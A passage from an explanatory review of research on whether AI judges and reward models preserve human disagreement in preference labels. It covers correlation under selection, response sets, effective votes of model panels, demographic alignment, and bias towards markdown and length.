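r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Keeping the 65% of pairs with averages closest to zero gives u = 0.51 if the averages follow a bell curve and u = 0.65 if they are evenly spread. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and ordinary correlation, so it is only approximate for rank correlations.

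| Source of the scores | All 500 pairs | Expected on the 325 most disputed, from selection alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.239 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.032 |
| Tulu reward model | 0.404 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.169 |
| Llama-3.1-8B's likelihoods | 0.431 | 0.24–0.30 | 0.271 |

Selection can account for the whole drop in Llama's correlation, more than half of the drop in the Tulu model's and roughly 40–55% of the drop in GPT-4o's. The remaining drops for GPT-4o and the Tulu model are weak evidence that judges have extra trouble with contested pairs. With 325 pairs, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.11 either way, and probably by more here because ten pairs share each prompt.

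The ratings of single answers have a similar problem. The researchers selected the answers with the most scattered ratings. An answer can average close to 1 or 5 only if nearly everyone agrees, so the selected answers tend to have averages near the middle, which again narrows the range. The smallest group, the top 2%, contained only 15 answers.

An average also can't represent the spread of opinion. An answer that 25 people all rate 3 has an average of 3, and so does an answer that 12 people rate 1, 12 rate 5 and one rates 3. A judge that scored both answers 3 would match the averages but wouldn't show that people were divided over the second answer.

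Jiang and colleagues used averages because they wanted to know whether models give similar scores to different answers that people like equally. This mattered to them because a reward model that scores one such answer much higher will train a language model to neglect the other. Correlation is a poor test of this too, since doubling every score gap leaves it unchanged. The size of the gaps between equally liked answers would be more informative.

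### What a direct comparison would need

To compare the distributions of AI and human verdicts, researchers need the share of the judge's verdicts that goes to each option, and the judge needs the same options people had, including a tie. Researchers could get these shares from the probabilities the judge reports or from repeated verdicts, though both methods have problems. The total variation distance between the judge's shares and people's would then measure the mismatch on each pair.

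That distance needs a human baseline, because even two panels drawn from the same population won't vote identically. If a population is evenly divided between two answers, two panels of four people will differ by 0.27 on average, and two panels of 25 by 0.11. A judge that always picks the same answer is 0.5 away from that population. With 25 votes per pair, researchers could tell such a judge from one that reproduces the division, but with four votes they would need to average over many pairs.

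Another test needs only one AI verdict per pair. Researchers can group pairs by how people voted and count how often the judge picks the less popular answer. A judge that mirrored people would pick it on about 40% of pairs that split people 60/40 and about 10% of pairs that split them 90/10. A judge that always followed the majority would never pick it, and one that guessed would pick it half the time in both groups. Infinity-Chat's 500 pairs have enough votes for this test. Neither test can separate lasting differences of opinion from people's own inconsistency, so researchers would also have to ask some people to judge the same pairs twice.

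### Gold labels and forced choices

Developers usually validate a judge more simply, by merging several people's ratings of each item into one "gold label" and counting how often the judge matches it. As the earlier example of 100 people showed, this gives the highest score to a judge that always picks the majority answer.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that some items have more than one reasonable rating. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on the reader's culture. If a form allows only one choice, people and AI judges may choose among the reasonable ratings in different ways, which creates a problem before anyone merges the ratings. Guerdan and colleagues propose that each rater instead give a "response set" of every option that seems reasonable.

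Suppose 100 people read a comment. Thirty think it is clearly toxic, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 40 think either answer is defensible. If everyone has to pick one answer and 36 of those 40 choose "toxic" out of caution, 66% of the answers are "toxic". An AI judge with the same mix of views that chooses "not toxic" whenever both answers are defensible would call the comment toxic 30% of the time, so it would appear to disagree badly with people. Another judge that firmly answers "toxic" 66% of the time and "not toxic" 34% of the time would match people's answers perfectly, even though it never finds both answers defensible.

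Guerdan and colleagues write the observed choices as

O = F(Eθ)

where θ is the distribution of people's considered response sets, E describes careless errors and F describes how people pick one option when several seem reasonable. The formula can be reversed to recover θ only if researchers can estimate the two distortions. It also assumes that both work the same way for every rater. That would fail if, for example, one community usually calls borderline comments toxic and another usually doesn't.

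The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, judges selected using forced choices performed 31% worse than those selected using response sets. On preference pairs, response sets could help separate one person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. An unsure person might mark both "A is better" and "tie" as reasonable, whereas in a divided group half might mark only A and half only B.

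### Unequal human baselines

An AI judge's agreement with a gold label means little unless we know how well a person would do on the same test. Studies often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled label to people's agreement with each other. This favours the judge, because pooling cancels out some of the quirks and mistakes in individual people's labels.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three sets of software-engineering ratings, which used a scale rather than preference pairs. Three people scored each of 1,163 code summaries, six scored each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes), and nine scored the readability of each of 124 pieces of code. The researchers used the median as the pooled label. For a fair baseline, they compared each person's ratings with the median of the others. They measured agreement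 with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Items | Judge with the pooled label | People with each other | One person with the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, contested | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Java summaries, contested | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Python summaries, contested | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

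Six people and GPT-4 rated how well commit messages explain the reason for a change. Over all messages, GPT-4 appeared to beat people on agreement by 0.75 to 0.69, but it fell slightly behind with the fair baseline. On the contested half of the messages, the fair baseline cut GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. The lead shrank to 0.03 when the researchers used three of the six people to pick out the contested messages and the other three to measure agreement.

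The fair baseline barely changed the results for the code summaries, which GPT-4-turbo judged for how fully they covered the code, so those results need a different explanation. He, Shan and colleagues suspected that the judge's apparent advantage came from how contested items were selected. An item counts as contested when the people who rated it disagree, so their measured agreement has to be low, but the judge's rating plays no part in the selection. To test this, the researchers put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two people disagreed. The person then appeared to beat the others by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. An apparent advantage on contested items is therefore not evidence that a judge understands disputed cases better than people do.

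The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the older judges in at most four of nine comparisons. Even on summaries that all three annotators had given the same score for content, the three models' agreement with that score was between 0.52 and 0.68.

He, Shan and colleagues propose a single score for ranking judges, Human-Ceiling Agreement. A score of 0 means a judge does no better than random ratings, and 1 means its ratings are as close to people's as people's are to each other's. The score gives more weight to items on which people agree. When commit messages are rated on their stated reason, the more contested half gets only 17% of the weight. An item that three people rate 1, 3 and 5 can get no weight, and between 4% and 34% of items are excluded. This weighting makes sense when disagreement is mostly noise, but a judge could ignore every minority view on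 the excluded items without lowering its score.

### When judges agree with people as well as people do

The strongest argument for AI labels is that AI judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the best-known example, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. If replacing a person with an AI judge leaves agreement unchanged, the judge might seem to be just one more annotator, whose labels should lose no more of the spread of opinion than any other single annotator's.

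An AI judge can even agree with individual experts more than the experts agree with each other. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions about executive decisions, and two experts graded six models' answers to each question. The two experts' rankings of the answers had a correlation of 0.34, measured by Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. The judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, had an average correlation of 0.47 with individual experts. The judge's correlation was also higher when the rankings were based on general criteria (0.48 against 0.35) or a checklist for each question (0.51 against 0.43).

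Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the judge represents people better than an expert does, noting that its scores were more extreme. Its average ratings of the six models ranged from 2.72 to 4.54 out of 5, while the experts' ranged from 3.04 to 4.14. More extreme scores can't fully explain the result, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores. A more likely explanation is that the judge followed the ordering that experts share and departed from it less than individual experts did.

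Suppose each expert's score is the sum of a shared part and a personal part. If two experts' scores correlate at r, the scores of a judge that reports only the shared part will correlate at √r with each expert's, which is higher than r unless r is 0 or 1. Converted to Kendall's tau, with the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve, an agreement of 0.34 between experts implies about 0.51 for such a judge. DeepSeek's 0.47 is close to that, whereas a judge that behaved like one more expert would have scored 0.34. Some of the personal part is carelessness or inconsistency, but some is real differences between experts, and a judge that reports only the shared part leaves out both.

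The same holds for a single preference pair. If a share p of people prefer A and the judge picks A with probability q, the judge's agreement with a random person minus the agreement between two random people is

(2p − 1)(q − p)

On any one pair, an AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other only if it picks the majority's choice more often than they do.

Agreement at or above the human level does suggest that the judge is tracking what people have in common, which is what a developer needs to rank models or filter out bad answers. But judges don't always reach that level. In all nine of He, Shan and colleagues' comparisons, people agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them, by margins from 0.04 to 0.31, though the difference for code readability could be due to chance.

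An AI judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other across a whole dataset and still leave out minority views, because its errors on easy pairs can offset its exaggeration of the majority on hard ones. Suppose half of a dataset's pairs divide people 90/10 and half divide them 60/40. Two random people agree on 82% of the first half and 52% of the second, or 67% overall. A judge that picks the majority answer on 80% of the 90/10 pairs and all of the 60/40 pairs will agree with a random person 74% and 60% of the time, which also averages 67%. By the usual test, the judge is as good as another person, but none of its labels on the 60/40 pairs match the view of the 40%.

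## Whether repeated judging or a panel of judges reproduces human disagreement

A single AI verdict can't show how people divide over a pair of answers, but a set of verdicts might. Developers can ask one judge many times, or several models once each, and use the vote shares as a soft label. This label reflects human opinion accurately only if the votes split on the same pairs that people split on, in similar proportions, and with the same answer in the lead. Most studies test only whether the votes split on the same items, and they usually find a weak relationship. The few that also test the proportions find large errors.

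### Four ways to make one judge vary

Resampling means resending the same prompt at a temperature above zero, so that the model picks its words partly at random. If the judge writes its verdict first, reading the token probabilities gives the same information in one call. At temperature 1, a judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.6 will choose A in about 60 of 100 runs. If the judge reasons first, that probability reflects only the reasoning it has just written, whereas resampling varies the reasoning too. Swapping the two answers shows whether the judge favors one position, and rewording the prompt shows whether its verdict depends on how the instructions are written. All four methods query the same model, so its verdicts may not vary as people's do.

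In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. At temperature 1, an average of 86% of verdicts matched the judge's most common verdict on that question. Each judge gave a different verdict from its usual one more than 20% of the time on eight questions, but hardly ever on about half of the 29. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely word, consistency rose to 95%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to technical effects such as rounding.

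The two judges' most common verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions (76%). Rewording the prompt changed a judge's most common verdict in 5 of 20 tests across ten questions and both judges. Changing either the model or the wording can therefore change a label that looks stable when one judge repeats one prompt.

The 86% figure mixes randomness in the judge's sampling with the effect of answer order, because Yagubyan randomised the order between runs. A judge that always picked whichever answer came first would score about 50%, even with no randomness in its sampling. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 72% of questions, and treats this as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so it may have been favouring its own writing.

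In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) separately measured how resampling, answer order and labels affected an AI judge's verdicts. The judge, gpt-6-luna, compared tutoring answers on behalf of a described student. For each pair they used four prompts, covering both answer orders and both ways of assigning the labels A and B, and sampled four verdicts from each prompt. The four verdicts from one prompt all agreed 73–79% of the time. The judge's preferences correlated at about 0.9 across the two labellings, but at only 0.65–0.72 across the two answer orders. All four prompts favoured the same answer on just 54–55% of pairs, so resampling one prompt would have missed much of the judge's uncertainty.

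When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, the answers aren't necessarily equally good. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on RewardBench, a benchmark in which every pair has a known better answer. They gave a judge one point for a correct choice and half a point for a tie. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% when they combined its most likely verdict from each order, and 73.1% when they averaged its probabilities across the orders before choosing a verdict. In many of the conflicts, the averaged probabilities therefore favored the better answer.

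### Why self-consistency doesn't measure spread

Nobody collected human labels for Yagubyan's 29 questions, so the study can't show whether the judges wavered where people disagree. The consistency figures can't settle this by themselves. Suppose that everyone prefers A on half of a dataset's pairs, and that people split 60/40 in favour of A on the other half. Four judges could behave as follows, with self-consistency measured as the share of verdicts that match a judge's most common verdict on each pair:

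| Judge | Votes for A where people are unanimous | Votes for A where people split 60/40 | Average self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Wavers on the wrong pairs | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Sides with the minority | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Never wavers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the judges have the same self-consistency, but only one reproduces human opinion. Low consistency therefore doesn't show that a judge preserves spread.

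A judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair can still preserve the spread of human opinion across many pairs. It might choose A on 60 of 100 similar pairs and B on the other 40 because of small differences between the pairs. If people also split 60 to 40, a reward model that pools those pairs would learn the right gap between the rewards for A and B, just as it can from one randomly chosen person's choice on each pair.

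Yagubyan recommends running a judge repeatedly and keeping the majority verdict, and found that 11 runs usually give the same result as 50. Keeping only the majority verdict makes sense for a benchmark that needs one stable winner, but in training data it would delete the less common verdicts, whether they were noise or a real sign of disagreement.

### Does a judge's uncertainty track human division?

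The most encouraging evidence comes from Puech and colleagues. They turned the 16 verdicts on each pair into a probability that the student would prefer the judge's favoured answer. Two of the study's authors then read the same student profiles and judged 204 comparisons without seeing the judge's output. They agreed with each other more often where the judge was more confident:

| Judge's probability for its favourite | Comparisons | The two people agreed | Expected agreement if each person followed the judge's probability |
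|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 38 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 78 | 63% | 68% |
| 0.9 (the maximum) | 88 | 82% | 82% |

The last column gives the probability that two people agree if each picks the judge's favourite with probability c, which is c² + (1 − c)². When c is 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

The rise from 55% to 82% is evidence that the judge was less certain where people were more likely to differ. The close match in the bottom row is weaker evidence that the probabilities are right, because it depends on the researchers' smoothing formula. Whenever all 16 verdicts agreed, the formula set the probability to 0.9, although the raw share was 100%. A different formula would have given a different predicted rate of agreement. In the middle band the judge was overconfident: the two people chose its favourite 66% of the time, but its average stated probability was 80%.

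The lowest band has only 38 comparisons, so chance alone could move the 55% by about 16 percentage points either way. One of the two people had also written the student profiles. Both were predicting what a described student would want, so their disagreements came from reading the profile and the answers differently. In ordinary preference data, people report their own tastes, and the judge usually has no profile to work from.

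Wang and colleagues used ordinary human verdicts and found a weaker link. They measured how widely GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B spread their probabilities across the possible verdicts, and correlated this with the spread of human verdicts on 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the prompt. For Llama, it was 0.14 to 0.24 when the model scored the answers and about zero when it chose between them directly.

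These figures probably understate the true link. The published counts imply that each of the 961 comparisons had only two or three human verdicts, too few to measure precisely how divided people are, and this imprecision lowers any correlation. Both models are also old by current standards.

On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement about helpfulness, correctness and coherence (0.24 to 0.36), but not about complexity or verbosity. That may be a serious gap, because Zhang and colleagues found that length and level of detail were the most common cause of split votes. On HelpSteer2-Preference, a version in which people compared two answers, Wang and colleagues found severe position bias and no correlation between uncertainty and human disagreement.

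They also tested whether the judge's full set of probabilities matches people's verdicts more closely than its single most likely verdict. They placed "A wins" at 0, a tie at 0.5 and "B wins" at 1, and measured how far, on average, the judge's verdicts would have to move to match the human ones. When GPT-4o chose between MT-Bench answers without reasoning, using its probabilities reduced the distance only from 0.226 to 0.203. For Llama, the distance rose from 0.336 to 0.356. The probabilities helped more with ratings of single answers, where GPT-4o's distance for helpfulness fell from 0.218 to 0.188.

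Probabilities over scores have a further weakness when opinion is polarised. If half of a group rates an answer 1 and half rates it 9, the ratings form two peaks. Wang and colleagues measured how far a distribution departs from a single peak, which would give about 0.78 for that group. For GPT-4o's distributions over scores from 1 to 9, the average was at most 0.012. Two-peaked distributions must therefore have been rare, but the average doesn't show how GPT-4o scores polarising answers, because it includes many answers on which people probably agreed.

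Written reasoning removes most of the variation that these methods rely on. When GPT-4o compared MT-Bench answers directly, the average standard deviation of its verdicts was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. An even split between the two answers would give 0.5. Bai and colleagues had seen the same effect when their judge wrote out its reasoning first. Wang and colleagues sampled only one chain of reasoning per comparison. Sampling many might restore some of the spread, but they did not test this.

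### How many independent votes a panel contains

Developers sometimes use a panel of different models, which could disagree in ways that one model's repeated verdicts don't. AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback, drew its labels from a pool of differently prompted models. A panel adds less if its members make the same mistakes.

Suppose that n judges each make errors with variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

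s² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average over m fully independent judges would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's number of effective votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 RewardBench pairs, the average correlation (ρ) between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 4.9. Hossain and colleagues warn that the 3.5 figure describes lost information and doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

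Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8. There was a similar sign of shared tendencies in Puech and colleagues' study, where the two AI judges agreed on 81.4% of comparisons, while the two people agreed on 69.6%.

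A low number of effective votes doesn't by itself show that a panel has lost human disagreement. Hossain and colleagues counted a verdict as an error if it differed from a single reference label. By that test, people who hold a minority view also make errors, and their errors fall on the same pairs. Suppose ten randomly chosen people judge a dataset where opinion is unanimous on half the pairs and split 60/40 on the other half. Measured against the majority verdict, each person's error rate is 0% on the unanimous pairs and 40% on the split ones. Any two people's errors then correlate at 0.25, and the ten people are worth only 3.1 effective votes, fewer than Hossain's ten models were worth. A panel's effective votes therefore have to be compared with those of people judging the same items.

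### Panels tested against 100 people per item

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a panel of models with people using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. Most of the items ask whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The rest ask which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items from each of three sets. The nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes, while ten people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. The models' departures from the majority therefore overlapped more than people's did. The human estimate draws each label independently from the pooled votes, so a real panel whose members had similar backgrounds might score lower.

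The nine models disagreed more on items that divided people, but the rank correlation was only 0.30. They also matched the proportions of human votes poorly. Kohli sorted one set of items into thirds by how much people disagreed and measured the total variation distance between the models' votes and the people's. The distance was 0.19 for the least disputed third, 0.26 for the middle third and 0.35 for the most disputed.

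Part of that rise is unavoidable with only nine votes. On average, the votes of nine randomly chosen people would be 0.08 away from the opinions of a population divided 90/10, 0.14 away for an even two-way split, and 0.18 away for an even three-way split. The models' distances are about twice as large.

On 51 of the 1,000 items, none of the nine models chose the most common human label, so a training set built from the panel's votes would contain no votes for that label on about 5% of the items. On average, about 35% of people chose the panel's label on these 51 items. The models were unanimous on 319 items, including 29 of the 51.

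Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models. They asked how many randomly chosen people would match the votes of all 100 equally well. For m people, the expected squared distance from the full human distribution is

J / m, where J = 1 − Σ h²

and h is the share of people who chose each label. Dividing J by the panel's squared distance, with both averaged over the items, gives its equivalent in people. On the three ChaosNLI sets, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

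Even a count of two people can overstate how much disagreement a panel records. On a 60/40 item, J is 0.48. A panel that votes unanimously for the majority has a squared distance of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so it counts as 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 people. On a 90/10 item, a unanimous majority vote counts as nine people. Across a dataset split equally between the two kinds of item, a panel that always votes this way counts as 1.9 people.

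The result was worse on a task that depends more on personal values. Li and colleagues had a different set of 32 models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, and compared the labels with the votes of at least 50 people per comment. The 32 models were equivalent to 1.5 people. Because the models also changed, the task may not explain the whole difference.

Developers could not repair these panels by subtracting the same lean towards one label from every item. In the three ChaosNLI sets, a constant lean accounted for at most 11% of the squared error. The rest varied from item to item, so correcting it would require knowing how people had voted on each one.

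Changing the prompt or temperature didn't make the models more independent either. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, but the nine models were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason first lowered the count to 1.9. In Li and colleagues' panel, reordering the options changed some labels, but in 86 of 91 tests the new labels stayed closer to the other models' labels than they would have if the changes had been random. None of these tests gave the models different personas, which might have a larger effect.

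Choosing a panel's members carefully helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower but made different mistakes. The new panels came closer to the human distribution in all eight cases, and their majority votes were slightly more accurate. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new data.

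### Finding contested items without measuring the split

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives more support to using a panel to detect disagreement. In the study, 13 models, 165 crowd workers and the three authors followed the same written rules to classify texts from 14 political science studies, 100 texts per study. Both the models and the crowd workers disagreed more among themselves on texts that also divided the authors. Recent models agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other.

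Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and unclear rules cause much of the disagreement among people and among models. Clearer rules did increase agreement among people and between people and models. They suggest using disagreement between models to decide which texts people should review.

Like Kohli's study, this one found that models disagree more where people do. But when three people answering yes or no disagree, they always split two to one, so their votes can't distinguish a population split 55/45 from one split 75/25. The study therefore supports using a panel to find disputed texts, but it can't show whether the panel's vote shares are right. The result may also not apply to preferences, because clearer rules can settle what counts as a threat in a political speech but won't make someone who likes short answers prefer a long one.

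A panel can detect a dispute and still misreport it. Suppose that people split 60/40 in favour of answer A, and nine models vote on the same pair:

| Panel's vote (A to B) | Distance from the people | Fitted reward gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 0.40 | No limit | Misses the dispute |
| 8 to 1 | 0.29 | 2.08 | Finds it but understates the minority |
| 5 to 4 | 0.04 | 0.22 | Roughly right |
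| 3 to 6 | 0.27 | −0.69 | Finds it but reverses the majority |

On pairs where people prefer A by 60/40, a reward model trained on their own votes would learn a reward gap of 0.405. If a panel voted 9 to 0 on every undisputed pair and 8 to 1 for A on every 60/40 pair, its disagreement would identify the disputed pairs perfectly, but a reward model trained on its votes would learn that people prefer A by eight to one on those pairs.

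Even when a panel is used only to detect human disagreement, it may miss many disputes. Kohli's correlation of 0.30 means that the models' disagreement accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how items rank by human disagreement. None of these studies compared a panel with a full distribution of human preferences on the same preference pairs.

Developers often use panels to remove doubtful labels. Hossain and colleagues describe a common method, which is to keep a pair only if enough judges agree on it. When people disagree about a pair, this filter removes it if the panel splits and labels it with one side's choice if the panel agrees, so the resulting data doesn't record the disagreement in either case.

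## Which views AI judges and reward models favour when people differ

When an AI judge reduces a divided vote to one winner, the data loses the opinions of people who preferred the other answer. Those people can be a minority in several senses. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A, the other 40 are a numerical minority on that pair, whatever their backgrounds. Black annotators may be a small share of a dataset's annotators and still side with the majority on most pairs. People who prefer plain prose to headings and bullet points share a taste, which may or may not be rare. A judge could match every racial group's average ratings and still pick the formatted answer each time, so evidence about how a judge treats one kind of minority doesn't show how it treats the others.

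### Reward models and survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured whose opinions seven open reward models come closest to. The main test used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle gave each reward model a question, its list of options and one of those options as the answer, and repeated this for every option. A softmax function then turned the scores into shares:

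share of option c = e^(r_c) / Σ e^(r)

If a model scores four options 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, its "opinion distribution" is about 46%, 28%, 17% and 10%. For questions whose options have a natural order, Elle compared this distribution with a group's answers using

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the share of answers that would have to move for the two to match, multiplied by the number of steps they would move. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

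The seven models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They also came close to people with incomes under $30,000 and people who chose "Other" as their political party. They were furthest from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The models ordered the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their rankings were most alike for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost unrelated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). On questions built from PRISM, the correlations within single traits were lower, from 0.08 to 0.66.

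Elle reasons that if models' preferences were independent, every group would rank about equally across them, so a consistent order must reflect a shared bias. But the same order could appear if the models had no preference among the options. Suppose a reward model gives each of four options 25%. One group answers 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and another answers 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The model's alignment is 0.93 with the first group and 0.65 with the second, only because the first group is more divided. Groups with strong political or religious views may give more lopsided answers, which would put them near the bottom for any model that scores the options about equally. Comparing each result with that of a model that scores every option equally would help separate the two explanations.

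The size of the scores is also a problem, because doubling the four scores in the earlier example raises the top option's share from 46% to 64% without changing the order of the options. Reward models learn to compare answers to chat prompts, and a bare survey option such as "A very good thing" is an unusual answer. Elle tested the effect of the prompt's format on only one question, and the rankings did not change. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. At least one of them, Starling, comes from a project that used AI feedback, but Elle did not compare models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels.

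Reward models get some of their biases from the pretrained model they are built on, not from preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from different base models on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 pairs mostly removed it between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and Qwen, a third model family.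 Mostly one-word answers are a narrow test of values, but the results show that a developer could collect perfectly representative labels and still get a reward model with a bias that didn't come from the annotators.

### Demographic groups and AI judges

Judges that rate texts seem to favour different people from those favoured in Elle's study. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were on a five-point scale, and compared the probabilities the models gave each point with the ratings of different groups. When not told to represent anyone, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap in alignment between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability by one step on the scale. The gaps between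 men and women were below 0.01.

Black annotators gave fewer ratings per text than White annotators, and a small set of ratings is harder to match because its distribution is uneven. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of annotators from each group. The gaps shrank, but the groups stayed in the same order for the instruction-tuned models.

The difference from Elle's result on education could come from the task, the models or the way a flat distribution favours divided groups. Neither study had models choose between two answers to a prompt. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) studied content moderation. When it built a model's profile from one of three datasets and compared it with annotators from a fourth, the profile was closest to women aged 30–50 from Oceania and farthest from men aged 18–30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. When the profile and the annotators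 came from the same dataset, the closest groups varied by model.

Group averages also hide most of the disagreement. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black annotators rated comments only 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four men and four women gave one Reddit comment the same average rating, 0.375. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. A judge could match the women's average and still not represent the opinions of the three who didn't choose the middle.

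### Markdown, length and other tastes

Zhang and colleagues found that format is a common cause of split votes. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how AI judges respond to format, using 50 pairs of answers with the same content. One answer was in markdown (markup for headings, bullets and bold text) and the other in plain prose. Each judge saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. In another 50 pairs, one answer was usually a padded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long. The table gives the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other.

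| Judge | Lean towards markdown | Lean towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

These scores count any preference as bias, but people may like markdown too. To find out, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

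The human figure of 57% is weak evidence. One of the two annotators, Soumik, knew the hypothesis and could see which answer had the formatting. With only 60 verdicts, chance could move the figure by about 13 points either way, so the smallest gap, 17 points, might be noise, though the largest is very unlikely to be. The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would if each chose at random with a 57% lean. The test therefore can't show whether people have lasting and opposite tastes in formatting or simply don't care.

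If the figures held for a larger group, the effect on training would be substantial. Ignoring ties, the reward gap between markdown and prose is 0.28 when markdown is preferred in 57% of labels, and 3.5 when it is preferred in 97%. The preference of people who like prose would be reflected in 3% of the labels instead of 43%.

Soumik also found that the preference for markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, but had little or no preference for it in creative writing. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so some of this preference could be a sensible judgment that a larger group of people would share.

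That is why the comparison with people matters. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should correct a judge relative to human preferences and not to zero, because removing a preference that people share would make the judge less like them. Their statistical model writes the judge's underlying score for a pair as

Z_judge = β Z_human + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

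where each X is a feature such as length or formatting. If people and the judge value markdown equally, its coefficient γ is zero, however strong the preference. The model gives each pair a single human score, however, so it can detect a judge's departure from people in general but not from one group of them.

### What judges give weight to

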